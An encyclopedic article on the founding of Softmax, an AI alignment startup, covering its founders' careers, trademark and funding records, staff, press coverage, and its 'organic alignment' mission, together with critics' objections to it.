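# The founding of Softmax by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin

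## The three founders before Softmax

Softmax is a San Francisco company that researches AI alignment. Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin announced it in March 2025. The company shares its name with a standard machine learning function that turns a list of scores into probabilities.

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue goals that are good for, or shared with, the people they affect. The business press tends to describe it more narrowly. Fortune (2024), reporting on a different alignment startup, described it as helping companies ensure that their AI systems "act according to their intentions". The wider definition matters because a system could follow its owner's intentions and still harm everybody else.

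In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to earn more. Terry (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives robot control and superhuman game play as famous examples. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several learning agents share one environment. Each agent's behavior then becomes part of the others' environment, as Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. When one agent improves, the problem facing the rest changes. Softmax works with simulations of this kind, according to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Bloomin is the only one of the three founders with a record in that field.

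### Emmett Shear

Shear spent most of his career in live video. In 2005 he was in the first group of founders to go through Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives young companies money and advice in return for shares. Sam Altman and the founders of Reddit were in the same group. Shear then co-founded Justin.tv, a site for live broadcasts. The biography accompanying Clearer Thinking's *Worldviews, altruism, and embracing variance* (2024), a podcast interview by Spencer Greenberg, gives the date as 2006. Gutelle's *Former Twitch CEO Emmett Shear has a new AI startup*, published on the trade site Tubefilter in December 2024, gives 2007. One date may be when the company started and the other when the site opened. Twitch, where people broadcast themselves playing video games, split off from Justin.tv in 2011.

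According to Gutelle, Shear became chief executive of Twitch in 2011 and stayed for twelve years. Shear told Greenberg that when he reached OpenAI in late 2023, he had "15 years of training of being a CEO", which would put his start in about 2008, before Twitch existed. He was probably speaking loosely and counting his years at Justin.tv, so 2011 is the better date for Twitch.

Amazon bought Twitch in 2014, and Shear went on running it until March 2023. When he left, he cited the recent birth of his son, The Information reported. His last year there had also been difficult, with changes among senior staff and in how Twitch split its revenue with streamers, and the site was still losing money. He had also been a part-time partner at Y Combinator since 2011. Softmax's team page, *Who we are*, lists this only as "Partner at YC". Shear told Greenberg that he was a visiting partner who worked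 with about three group partners and looked after perhaps 15 startups.

Eight months after leaving Twitch, Shear briefly ran OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, its chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief. Within three days it had replaced her with Shear, who was not its first choice, according to The Information. The board had removed Altman before Shear arrived, so Gutelle is wrong to write that Shear "ousted" him.

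Shear told Greenberg he took the job because he thought he could help whether or not the board had made a terrible mistake, since he did not really want to be chief executive. If something else was going on that he did not understand, he could quit. He spent about a day talking to people in and around the company, trying to work out what had happened between Altman and the board and what would be best for OpenAI. He decided it was best to undo what the board had done, and spent about a day and a half on that. By Monday afternoon Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had suggested that Altman might come back, and late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that he would. Shear said he served for "two and a half, almost three" days.

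This is Shear's version, and it leaves out what he said to Altman or to the directors, so it is hard to judge how much he contributed to the reversal. He said the dismissal was obviously a mistake in hindsight, but that the directors might have made "the correct mistake" given what they knew at the time. He was also a little surprised that everyone involved seemed mostly honest about their reasons. Softmax now lists him as having been "extremely interim CEO at OpenAI". He had no time there to do research or to change how the company built its models.

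In the same interview, published on June 13, 2024, before Softmax was public, Shear discussed AI risk. He thought that AI as a new and more powerful kind of tool needed no special treatment, and that society should wait for actual harms and then act against them, because people often fail to predict harms correctly. He was much more worried about an AI that could build a slightly smarter AI, which could then build another. He compared this to a critical nuclear reaction, with no clear end point, and thought the danger could be on the scale of the end of the world if the process went wrong. He said that anyone working towards such a system should have to register, and that somebody should test each new system to see how close it was. Near the threshold, he thought developers should probably slow down or stop unless they had a very good reason to believe they understood what would follow. He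 thought that point was still "quite far" off.

He differed from conventional AI-risk advocates, though. Earlier in the conversation he had criticized people who declare AI extinction risk the most important problem in the world, saying that nobody can know this. By December 2024, according to Gutelle, he had also commented publicly on proposed AI regulation, favored more transparency and criticized chatbots' personalities.

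In June 2024, Shear proposed a way for outsiders to watch developers and restrain them if necessary, but not yet a method for building a safe system. He came closest to Softmax's later ideas in a passage about money and democracy, where he said he found coordination problems more fascinating than engineering problems. One of his examples was the human body, where hormones and nerves coordinate cells that each lack information about the whole. He was making a point about how groups work and did not apply it to AI.

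Softmax also describes him as an "independent researcher in alignment and agency" before the company began, but its own page is the only source for this. The podcast's June 2024 biography describes him as an entrepreneur and investor who was still advising startups.

### Adam Goldstein

Goldstein came to alignment through biology. He is not the Adam Goldstein who runs the air-taxi company Archer Aviation. He was born in 1988, started a software company at 14, wrote computer manuals with the technology journalist David Pogue at 16, and studied at MIT. In 2010 he founded the travel search site Hipmunk with Steve Huffman, a Reddit co-founder who had gone through Y Combinator with Shear. Goldstein and Shear may have met through Huffman. Concur, a travel and expenses company owned by SAP, bought Hipmunk in 2016. Goldstein stayed on as chief executive until December 2018, and the site closed in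 2020.

He later joined the laboratory of Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University in Massachusetts. The Levin Lab lists him as a past visiting scientist, but Softmax's page is again the only source for what he worked on there. It mentions cell signaling, bioelectricity and "basal cognition", meaning simple forms of memory and decision-making in living things without brains.

Levin's lab, which moved to Tufts in 2008, studies how cells work together to build and repair a body of the right shape. According to Tufts University, the lab uses techniques from AI and neuroscience to find out what information tissues hold and how they store, process and communicate it. Much of the work is on bioelectricity, meaning the voltages across cell membranes and the currents between cells. These signals are best known in nerves, but other tissues have them too.

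The lab's most striking results come from planaria, a kind of flatworm. When a planarian is cut into pieces, each piece normally regrows into a complete worm. Levin's group found that precise bioelectrical signals could make a piece grow two heads instead. One brief treatment, without gene editing, was enough to make the worms keep regenerating with two heads in later rounds, as described in the Wyss Institute's *Mike Levin on electrifying insights into how bodies form*. Levin's 2023 review *Bioelectric networks* covers related findings in amphibians, where a short electrical signal can trigger the growth of a whole eye and the tissue forms the internal detail without further instruction.

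In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, Levin (2024) treats this sort of development and repair as the behavior of a "collective intelligence of cells". *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), which he co-wrote, gives a mechanism. Many cells connect through gap junctions, channels that let molecules pass directly from one cell into the next. If an injury causes a spike of calcium in one cell, the calcium spreads to its neighbors, and nothing about it marks which cell was injured, so information about the injury now belongs to the group. On this account, the cells cooperate because "the size of the self" has grown, not because any of them has become less selfish.

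Softmax takes its central analogy from this research and hopes for something similar between AI systems and people, which it calls organic alignment. The idea of a "self" that grows is an interpretation of what cells do, not a laboratory result like the two-headed worms. The mechanism also depends on cells being unable to hide information from one another, and AI agents with separate memories lack that limitation unless someone designs it in.

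### David Bloomin

Of the three founders, Bloomin had done the research closest to Softmax's later work. The company credits him with two decades of building large-scale infrastructure at Google, Facebook and Asana, a maker of work-management software. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, lists the same three employers in its profile *David Bloomin*, but gives "over 20 years" as his total time in software engineering. Speakers often supply such profiles themselves, so it may not be an independent check.

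Bloomin's account fits the looser version better. He gave it in Thoughtforms Life's *Economics, deep learning, and basal cognition*, an undated conversation with Levin and Benjamin Lyons, a former stockbroker who studies the economics of collective intelligence. After college, in the 2000s, Bloomin co-founded a startup that aimed to build artificial general intelligence, AI with broad abilities like a person's. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, was either a co-founder or the first employee, but the automatic transcript is too garbled to tell which. Bloomin then worked at Google, Facebook and Asana, mostly on distributed systems, and left his job about three years before the recording to return to AI. He mentions that the book *Plurality* has just come out, which suggests the recording is from around 2024.

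The economist Glen Weyl, who co-wrote that book, founded the Plurality Institute with him. The institute aims to establish an academic field devoted to large-scale human cooperation. One of Bloomin's examples was using language models to calm arguments in comment sections and move people towards consensus. He already had a broad notion of alignment, which covered agreeing on what to do, what is true and what to value. He thought these had to develop together, since people who want different things will also ask different questions about the world.

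Bloomin's earliest firmly dated multi-agent work is from 2023. *Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated world in the style of an online role-playing game, normally with 128 agents that forage for food and water, fight, practice professions and trade on a market. Bloomin is a co-author, and the paper credits him with the engine, the software that runs the world. The new engine ran about 3,000 agent steps per second on one processor core, compared with 800 to 1,000 for the old one. This speed is useful because agents learn from enormous numbers of steps and simulation is often the bottleneck.

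A competition on this platform followed, with more than 200 participants and submissions. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez et al., 2025) lists Bloomin under the Plurality Institute. Each agent received a task at the start of a game, and the score was the share of tasks completed. In the final round the best entry completed about 25%, against 6% for the organizers' baseline. Agents could give away items and gold, but both co-winning teams switched off those actions. One team explained that giving did not help when the competition took no account of teamwork, and the other said it was usually a poor move.

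Bloomin's own project, Metta, is named after the Pali word for loving-kindness. In the abstract of *Metta Learning*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Bloomin takes his inspiration from kin selection, the theory that genes can spread by making animals help relatives who carry the same genes. From the gene's point of view, he told Levin, it does not matter whether you reproduce or your brother reproduces twice. Metta imitates this by giving an agent's kin part of its reward, so agents have something to gain from helping their kin. Two agents that share everything are in effect a single agent with two bodies, while strangers share nothing and many pairs fall somewhere in between.

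Bloomin argues for this on grounds of intelligence as much as kindness. He reasons that agents keep learning only if their environment always holds something new to learn, and that other learning agents are the best source of novelty. Chess and Go programs improve this way by playing against themselves. But in a purely competitive game, an agent that tries anything unusual soon loses to opponents who use the dominant strategy, so every agent gets stuck on that strategy. If some of the others are partial kin, an agent can risk experimenting, and it can also learn to form coalitions and establish trust.

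Lyons asked what would happen if people unknowingly lived in families that were not really theirs. Bloomin replied that an agent learns to respond to whatever marker identifies its kin during training, and that one could change the marker arbitrarily afterwards. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to achieve alignment through kinship, because the agent has learned to help whoever carries the marker, and people would benefit only if they reliably carried it.

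The simulation, MettaGrid, is simple. Agents move around a grid, gather resources, convert them into energy and spend it at a "heart altar" for rewards. They can raise shields and attack one another; an attack freezes the victim and lets the attacker steal its resources. Metta AI, the open-source project that publishes the code, describes several kinship schemes, from random scores for each pair of agents to teams and clans. PyPI's *MettaGrid Environment*, the package description, also lists sharing resources among the things agents can do. However, Metta AI's *MettaGrid Environment*, the documentation of a version that the project archived in April 2026, marks the action for transferring resources as "currently not implemented".

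Bloomin probably wrote the code, though there is little direct evidence. His username on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, is "daveey", and Exceeds AI credits a developer called Daveey with building both Metta and MettaGrid, in a profile that looks machine-written. The talks Bloomin gave under his own name describe the same design.

Neural MMO certainly predates Softmax, but it is harder to tell whether Metta does. Bloomin presented Metta at a Foresight Institute event in 2024, and the institute posted the recording, *Metta Learning @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (Bloomin, 2025), on March 3, 2025, so the project is older than the company's announcement. But Shear and Goldstein were already working by then on an unannounced startup, Stem AI, which the press reported in December 2024. The public description of the Metta code was written later, since it includes an installation option for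 Softmax employees, and some of the game's details may date from after the founding.

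## Company records, investors and staff

Three months before Softmax's launch, Gutelle reported on Stem AI and guessed that it might aim to make AI models more personable and ethical. He took the names of its founders, Shear and Goldstein, from another outlet's report, and the financial details from PitchBook, a commercial database of private companies and their fundraising. PitchBook listed Stem AI as a "developer of artificial intelligence software" and recorded a seed round (a startup's first substantial sale of shares to outsiders) of $41 million, with a16z among the investors. Gutelle did not mention Bloomin, who may have joined later or been overlooked.

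### From Stem AI to Softmax

The best evidence that Stem AI became Softmax is a trademark application. On March 6, 2025, Stem AI, Inc. applied to the US Patent and Trademark Office to register the name "Softmax", according to *SOFTMAX*, a copy of the official record on the commercial site trademarkregistration.app. The application covers software for generating AI that "understands, cooperates with, and aligns with" human behavior, preferences, biology, morality and ethics, as well as research and consultancy in AI alignment. The mention of biology fits Goldstein's time in Levin's laboratory.

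This Stem AI is almost certainly the company Gutelle wrote about, although the application names none of the founders. An unrelated company would have had to choose both names and the same field, in the same city, in the month that Softmax launched.

The company's legal history is less clear. A later copy of the same record, *SOFTMAX Trademark*, lists the owner as Softmax, Inc., and an entry for August 21, 2025 reads "automatic update of assignment of ownership". The trademark office records transfers between companies and changes of company name through the same system, so Stem AI, Inc. may have renamed itself, or the founders may have set up a second company and moved the trademark into it.

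The company more likely changed its name. Both names appear at 2261 Market Street, suite 10643, in San Francisco, and a startup that only wants a new name has little reason to create a new company. The suite number looks like a rented mailbox, so the address doesn't show where anyone worked, but two unrelated companies would be unlikely to share it. Filings with the state where the company incorporated would show whether it changed its name, but the trademark record does not list that state.

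Softmax, Inc. was certainly filing under its own name by November 21, 2025, when it applied from the same address to trademark the phrase "Competition for Cooperation". This second application is more practical than the first. It covers software for building and running multi-agent systems, and the hosting of AI competitions, according to trademarkregistration.app's *COMPETITION FOR COOPERATION*. Softmax has since built cogames, an open-source package along these lines that uses multiplayer games to measure the social intelligence of AI agents. In the first game, teams compete for territory and their members take on specialized roles such as miner and scout, according to *Softmax*, an entry in Deep Tech Week's event directory.

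The application for the name "Softmax" was still pending in spring 2026. The trademark office had allowed it in November 2025, but would not register the name until the company showed that it was using the name in trade for the listed goods and services. In April 2026 the company asked for more time and got it. Applicants often do this, but the request suggests that Softmax was not yet offering everything it had listed a year after its launch.

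Deep Tech Week gives 2025 as the year of Softmax's founding, which is right for the name and the public launch, but the company itself is probably older. If PitchBook is right that a16z joined a seed round in 2024, Stem AI must have existed by then. The founders applied for the new name in March 2025, announced the company that month, and had changed the owner's name on the trademark record by late August. Softmax, Inc. could have been incorporated in 2025 only if it was a separate company from Stem AI.

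### The $41 million

PitchBook is the only source for the $41 million figure. Such databases draw on regulatory filings, news reports and information from companies and investors. The total can be accurate, but a reader who sees only that number cannot tell where it came from or whether it includes money investors had promised but not yet paid. A statement from the company would be stronger evidence, because the company knows what it received and its investors would notice a false number. A Form D would also be a good source. US companies usually file this short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission after selling shares privately. The form shows how much the company has sold, but not how much each investor bought.

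The Deep Tech Week directory lists the amount as "undisclosed" in an entry last updated in May 2026. The entry may not reflect a thorough search, but it suggests that Softmax had not publicized a figure by then.

If the $41 million figure is right, the round was large, since most seed rounds raise a few million dollars. Softmax had about ten people when it launched, so the round would have come to roughly $4 million per person, enough to pay salaries for years without revenue. Computing costs could shorten that considerably.

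The sources also disagree about timing. Gutelle says a16z invested in 2024, while Deep Tech Week says Softmax raised funding in 2025 "led by or including" a16z, Lionheart Ventures and Plural. There may have been two rounds, with some of these firms joining only in the second. Or the directory may have dated all the funding to the year of the launch, as it seems to have done with the founding. The phrase "led by or including" suggests that whoever wrote the entry did not know which firm had led. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the $41 million as the three firms' combined contribution, let alone to divide it between them.

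### The investors

The evidence of investment is clearest for Plural, a European venture capital firm (not the Plurality Institute, which Bloomin co-founded). Plural's portfolio page *Softmax* lists the company under "AI & Internet Infrastructure". This is close to conclusive evidence that Plural invested, because a venture firm has no good reason to list a company it does not own part of. The page does not give an amount, date or round, so Plural could have invested before or after the launch.

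The evidence that Lionheart Ventures invested in Softmax is nearly as good, though less direct. *Lionheart Ventures*, a page from St Anne's College, Oxford, where the firm's founder David Langer studied mathematics, describes a Silicon Valley firm that invests mainly in AI and mental health technology. Langer sits on Softmax's board. Investors in young companies often ask for a board seat, so his position is consistent with an investment by Lionheart. It doesn't prove one, because companies also appoint directors for their experience, and Langer founded Zesty, a company backed by Y Combinator that Square bought in 2018. But the directory also names Lionheart as an investor, and together with Langer's board seat, this makes the investment very likely.

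a16z is the most famous of the three firms, and its investment has the weakest support. Gutelle reported it on the strength of PitchBook's data, and the event directory repeats it. Neither quotes the firm or Softmax, and the directory may have relied on the earlier press coverage, in which case there is really only one source.

The firm's publications add little. In November 2025 it released a podcast in which general partner Erik Torenberg and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind talked to Shear about his work. The accompanying page, a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025), calls Softmax his "new company" and does not mention an investment. Shear's appearance does not prove that the firm owns a stake in Softmax. Venture firms like to promote companies they have backed, but the show has also featured Amazon's chief executive.

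a16z also publishes a list of its investments, but it leaves out companies that have not given it permission to disclose them. a16z updates the list monthly and warns that it may lack the most recent deals. A company's absence from the list would therefore not show that the firm had stayed out. On balance a16z probably did invest, since PitchBook had connected it with Stem AI before there was any Softmax to attract attention. How much it paid, and whether it led the round, is unknown. Firms that lead a large round often take a board seat, and nobody from a16z appears among Softmax's directors, but at the seed stage many investors do without one.

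### From ten people to twenty-three

Softmax launched as a "10-person start-up" that was "part research lab and part aspiring money maker", according to the interview that announced it, which the research site Alignment Forum carries as *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*. In November 2026 Softmax's team page listed two founders, Shear and Bloomin, and 21 other people, not counting the board, so the company had more than doubled in size in about 20 months. The comparison is rough, because the page does not separate employees from contractors or identify part-time staff, and journalists tend to round such numbers.

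Softmax is still small, with 21 people, most of whom seem to do technical work. Three work in operations and two in design. Malcolm Handley was the first employee of Asana, where Bloomin used to work, and S. Alex Smith led its infrastructure organization. Bloomin probably recruited them, or at least knew them. Others come from academic AI. James Boggs has a doctorate from the University of Michigan, where he worked on Soar, a long-running attempt to model the general structure of thought in software. He now builds ways to evaluate and train Softmax's agents. Subhojeet Pramanik, from a reinforcement learning laboratory at the University of Alberta, works on systems that keep learning over time. André von Houck, who has written a lot of open-source graphics software, works on the game engine.

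Softmax has also hired people whose backgrounds would be unusual at most AI companies, which fits its view that alignment is partly a question of how minds of any kind cooperate. Michael Smith co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques and has close ties to the AI safety community. At Softmax he builds memory and learning systems for collaboration. Malcolm Ocean is a writer and software designer interested in trust and in how groups think together.

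Softmax says its team's backgrounds include developmental biology, but the only person whose entry mentions biological research is Goldstein, who is no longer on the staff list. None of the ten people on the list with fuller biographies is a biologist, although the company draws on Levin's work. The other 11 have no biography beyond a job title, so there may be a biologist among them.

### Goldstein's change of role

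Goldstein used to have a much larger role in the company. *Adam Goldstein*, a speaker biography from the Institute of Art and Ideas, calls him "Co-Founder, Chairman, and Head of Research at Softmax". The *Adam Goldstein* page from HowTheLightGetsIn, a festival the institute runs, gives identical titles, so the two pages count as one source. Goldstein or Softmax probably supplied the text.

By November 2026 he was "Board Member and Founder Emeritus". "Emeritus" normally means that someone has given up a post but kept the title, so he has probably left the daily work of the company. Softmax still credits him with having "brought the organic alignment thesis into the company's multi-agent research". He no longer leads the research on this central idea, and nobody else on the page has the title of head of research or chairman.

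Softmax has not publicly explained the change or said when it happened. The event directory names only Shear and Bloomin as co-founders, and it describes Bloomin almost exactly as Softmax's team page does, with the same three employers in the same order. Its compilers may well have worked from a version of the page on which Goldstein had already been moved out of the list of founders. If so, his role had changed by May 2026, a little over a year after the launch. But the compilers could also have missed him by mistake, so the change can only be safely dated to between March 2025 and November 2026.

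Goldstein's departure from daily work need not mean a quarrel, since a company that had fallen out badly with him would be less likely to keep him as a director. The position could also give him considerable power, because a board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, as Shear had seen at OpenAI. The page lists only Goldstein and Langer, an investor, under "Board". Shear is probably a director too, as chief executives of startups usually are, and listed only once, under "Founders".

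## The announcement and the press coverage

The founders announced Softmax in late March 2025 through an interview with the technology journalist Ashlee Vance, the first Shear gave about the company. Vance published it through Core Memory, a media company he had started that January. Stem AI had applied to trademark the new name about three weeks before the announcement. Softmax put up a website around the time of the interview.

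### Vance's interview

Vance wrote that the ten-person start-up hoped to "fuse the goals of humans and AIs" through organic alignment. Shear told him the founders thought the same general principles governed the alignment of any group of intelligent learners, whether an ant colony, a human team or the cells of a body. In organic alignment, he said, each member of a group finds a role in something larger while keeping its own identity. He contrasted this with the "steering and control and direction" he saw at most companies that build large AI models, an approach Softmax calls hierarchical alignment.

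Shear was describing a belief, since the founders had not yet found these principles.

Core Memory was a small outlet for an interview with Shear, a former chief executive of Twitch and OpenAI. On March 13, about two weeks before the Softmax interview, its newsletter had about 15,000 subscribers, according to TBPN Digest's *Ashlee Vance launches Core Memory* (2025), a summary of an interview with Vance. Vance was planning 20 to 30 episodes that year, each about a single company, for an audience that wanted technical depth.

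The founders have not explained why they chose Vance, but he was likely to cover them favorably. He had spent 14 years at Bloomberg and written a best-selling biography of Elon Musk. In *Ashlee Vance launches media startup Core Memory*, Smith (2025) describes his approach as "generally optimistic" and calls him "a favored reporter for tech visionaries with big dreams". Vance complained to Smith that much mainstream technology reporting felt like activism. He was also writing a book about OpenAI, so he may well have known Shear already.

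Even so, Vance kept some distance from the idea, calling it "heady" and philosophical and promising only to do his best to capture it. His description of Softmax as an "aspiring money maker" proved accurate, as Shear was still saying in June that the company had no settled business model.

### How much rests on one interview

Someone also posted an excerpt from the interview on a forum for alignment researchers and added a list of collaborators from Softmax's website. The list named eleven people and one organization, and included Levin, the AI researchers Jeff Clune and Ken Stanley, the physiologist Denis Noble and the spiritual writer Ken Wilber. It must have been longer than the company's own staff list at the time. The post did not say whether the collaborations were joint experiments, occasional conversations or something in between. Levin's involvement is the easiest to believe, since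 Goldstein had been a visiting scientist in his lab and Bloomin had recorded a discussion with him.

The forum post added information but no independent reporting. Its text came from Vance, who got the information from the founders, and its list came from the company.

The trademark application and Gutelle's report on Stem AI are also sources for some of the basic facts. But the interview is the only source for the size of the staff at launch and for the founders' first public explanation of their aims. It also seems to be the first press coverage to present Bloomin as a founder, a role that Softmax's team page has since confirmed.

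Shear is a good enough source for most of this. He knew how many people worked for him, even if he or Vance rounded the number, and nobody is better placed to say what he intended. He is a less reliable source on money and research results, because a founder has reasons to present both favorably and an interviewer can rarely check them during a conversation. Later accounts of the company came mainly from podcasts, which have the same problem.

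### A business model that waits for a discovery

Shear gave his fullest known account of the business on June 24, 2025, on TBPN, a daily live show about the technology industry. When a host asked about the business model, Shear compared Softmax to a drug research company, which first has to "discover something awesome" and then works out how to sell it.

The comparison with a drug company makes Softmax's position look stronger than it was. A drug company may not know whether its compound will work, but it usually knows which disease it wants to treat and who would pay for a cure. A patent can keep competitors away for years, and clinical trials let investors judge progress before there is anything to sell. Softmax did not yet know what its product would be. If it found general principles of alignment, it would struggle to stop other companies from using them once they were public.

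Softmax was building software to run and train large numbers of simulated agents, and a host asked Shear whether another founder might simply sell it. Shear replied that he was "commercial enough" to think the company would probably sell anything it found really useful, "or give it away or something". Softmax has since given away some of the software, including the cogames package, and it could charge for hosting AI competitions.

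Shear said most of the company's work in June 2025 went into this software. He thought existing tools could not handle simulations with as many agents as Softmax needed. These agents are very small programs, unlike the agents other companies build from large language models.

Shear also explained why they need different tools. When developers train a language model on existing text, the text stays the same whatever the model does, so the main difficulty is processing enough of it across many processors at once. In a simulation, each action changes what the agent sees next. Old data shows only how an agent used to behave, and Shear called learning from it "almost worthless", so the simulation has to keep producing new experience during training.

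Shear slightly overstated this contrast. Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models after the first stage of training, and a model's own answers then affect what it learns from. The next guest on the episode, Brendan Foody, runs Mercor, which hires experts to help train AI models. He said reinforcement learning had become so effective that once developers had a way to measure a skill, models could reach the top score. Softmax's approach differs in having many agents learn together.

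Another difference is that most machine learning researchers want a model to converge, meaning that its behavior settles down during training. Shear wanted his agents to be "converging but not converged" for as long as possible. He said that agents that settle too early have only learned a task and have stopped exploring ways of dealing with one another. To prevent this, the team spent a lot of time choosing the agents' challenges and surroundings.

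There is good reason to believe this part of Shear's account. Bloomin had made a similar argument about Metta, a project he presented in a talk before the launch, and the published code contains a simulation of the same general kind. Neither the talk nor the code shows that the method produces alignment.

Shear said Softmax wanted to discover the principles of alignment and then scale them for everyone, but was still working on the first part. He thought the idea of scaling alignment was "a little bit ridiculous" until someone could reproduce it consistently in a lab, which implies that Softmax could not yet do so. Founders seldom understate their results in public, so this admission is more convincing than a claim of success would have been.

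Shear did offer one commercial argument for safer AI. He praised a pair of chatbots, made by the investor Cyan Banister, that can stop talking to a user if they judge the relationship unhealthy. He said large AI companies should copy this and would make more money in the long run, just as carmakers sell more cars when cars are safer. The analogy is weak because car buyers generally want to survive a crash, while someone who spends five hours a day with a flattering chatbot may not want it to cut them off. Shear was talking about other companies' products, but his argument bears on whether anyone would pay for what Softmax hopes to discover.

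### The podcasts

Shear said on TBPN that he ran the company and hired people, read research papers, helped the team with its main technical problems, and spent a lot of time "trying to get the word out". He apparently added that he no longer wrote code because it had become too involved, but the automatic transcript is garbled there.

In July 2025 Shear talked to the writer Patrick McKenzie at a conference in Berkeley for nearly an hour and a half, mostly about alignment and the future of AI. The conversation was released in September as the Complex Systems episode *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*. Softmax was evidently hiring that summer, because when McKenzie asked what work he now gave to AI, Shear said he had pointed a model at the company's website and internal wiki and asked it to write a job post, which took five seconds.

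Shear also sounded more urgent than he had a year earlier. In June 2024 he had told Greenberg that AI able to build better AI was "quite far" off. He now told McKenzie that "we haven't quite gotten there", but that AI models would be able to make more AI models within our lifetimes, and probably soon. He compared the change to the birth of biology or language. This expectation is hard to reconcile with the drug company comparison, since a laboratory that expects such a change soon cannot wait indefinitely for a discovery.

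The best-known of the later hosts was a16z, which released its interview on November 17, 2025. If a16z owns part of Softmax, as PitchBook's data indicates, it had a financial interest in making its guest look good. The interviewer, Torenberg, also runs the firm's marketing, according to a16z. The interview's page carries a notice that some of the firm's information comes from companies it has invested in, and that it has not independently verified this information. The notice is standard on a16z's posts, so it isn't evidence of a stake in Softmax, but it gives readers reason to expect little checking.

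The other guest, Séb Krier, leads work on AGI policy at Google DeepMind. He shared many of Shear's intuitions about alignment as a continuing process, but said he was less clear about what building this into an AI system would look like.

Another show, Cognitive Revolution, later published the same recording as *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, so the two episodes count as one interview. In an added introduction, its host, Nathan Labenz, said he was growing more excited about such approaches but warned that Softmax's plan was "easier said than done". He identified the recording as a16z's but did not mention the firm's reported investment. Only one chapter title in the episode's list mentions Softmax, together with "safe futures", and that chapter takes up about seven minutes of a recording that runs well over an hour.

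Shear told Torenberg that Softmax had made "some really interesting progress" but moved on without saying what it was, so a listener could not tell how large it was. A little earlier, he had described an AI that could learn from experience how to be good, as people do, and said that "no one has any idea how to do that". Both statements can be true, since a team can learn a lot about small simulated agents and still be far from its goal.

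Shear said that he hoped, above anything else, that Softmax would get people to focus on how to raise an AI that cares about those around it, and that he went on podcasts to spread that message. By this standard, the company could succeed without ever selling a product. The interviews are then part of its work, and the number he gives doesn't show how the research is going.

Shear added that this was the first company he had run where he could honestly say, "if someone beats us, thank God". He didn't expect that to happen, because he was confident in the team and its approach. His investors might feel differently, since Plural and the others could lose their money if another laboratory solved the problem first.

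## The stated mission and the objections to it

The fullest explanation of organic alignment is *Align to flourish*, the mission statement on Softmax's website. It seems to date from April 2025, just after the launch, and was still on the site in late 2026.

Softmax holds that all alignment between individuals comes from shared fundamental goals. Organic alignment happens when individuals who depend on one another also take on a common goal, the flourishing of their group as a whole. The company's main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells have very different day-to-day goals but share the deeper goal of the organism's flourishing. Aligned individuals therefore don't have to become alike, and a liver cell that behaved like a muscle cell wouldn't help the body.

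Softmax also thinks such a group can become a new individual, with goals that nobody could work out by adding up its members' goals. It sees the same process in animal packs, families, guilds and nations. It is hard to tell how literally the company means this. In its annotated reading list, *research that inspires us*, Softmax attributes beliefs to cells and tribes but leaves open whether an agent really has beliefs or is just easier to model that way.

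Softmax wants organic alignment among "all people, both human and digital". It expects some AI systems to become at least the equals of humans, and their flourishing would then be part of the shared goal. Most alignment research aims more narrowly to make AI systems safe and useful for humans.

### The case against control

In hierarchical alignment, an AI follows a set of rules or carries out a person's intentions. Softmax considers this the most common approach at AI companies. The company argues that it works well until the rules or the person in charge are wrong, which becomes more likely the smarter the AI is. If so, control would become less effective as AI systems get stronger, and the weak systems it works best on hardly need it.

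Softmax does not explain why a smarter subordinate makes this kind of error more likely. One plausible reason is that people will use a more capable AI in situations that whoever wrote the rule never considered. Another is that the AI will understand more than its overseer, so when they disagree, the overseer will more often be wrong. But a smarter AI is also better at working out what a badly worded instruction was meant to achieve, so greater capability also prevents some failures of control.

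Organic alignment, by contrast, is supposed to work better as AI becomes more capable, because it is a learning process that never stops and smarter agents are better at it. One critic on an alignment forum replied that this description fits scalable oversight just as well. Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, often with help from other AI systems, so it too could improve as AI does.

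The same critic guessed that organic alignment only softens the influence of the people who set up the training. This seems right for the simulations. Softmax's approach leaves more for the agents to learn, but a designer still has to decide what earns them a reward. In Bloomin's earlier simulations, the designer also chose how much of that reward the agents shared with their kin.

### The research plan

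People already align with one another by intuition, with help from rituals, flags, stories and team-building exercises. Softmax compares this to constructing buildings without understanding structural physics, which can produce impressive results but not a skyscraper. It wants a mathematical theory of organic alignment that would let people align at a much larger scale.

The work starts with multi-agent reinforcement learning in simple, game-like worlds. Softmax concludes that because all the agents are learning at once, they must learn how to learn and even explore different strategies for exploring.

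Softmax's first goal is to produce agents that can learn to align with each other in small groups, and to test its theoretical tools on them. If this succeeds, each group should begin to act as a larger, more capable agent. The behavior of these larger agents would then become the training environment for even more capable agents, which would learn to align at a greater scale. Softmax plans to repeat this cycle, improving its theory each time, until the agents are complex enough to enter into organic alignment with humans.

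The mission statement does not explain how a group becomes a single agent, or how researchers would distinguish members that share a goal from members that only act as if they do. It also does not specify a result that would make the company stop. The final step looks especially hard because agents in the earlier rounds align with others that grew up in the same worlds, which humans did not. As with Bloomin's kin markers, nothing guarantees that the agents would treat people the way they treat each other.

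Softmax describes its plan as "capabilities growth that leads with organic alignment the whole way". This is a frank description for a safety-minded company, since many alignment researchers worry about speeding up AI capabilities. The forum critic thought the direction might be valuable but might mostly help capabilities. If alignment fails to carry over from one scale to the next, Softmax will have made agents that are more capable and better at coordinating, without the alignment that was supposed to make them safe.

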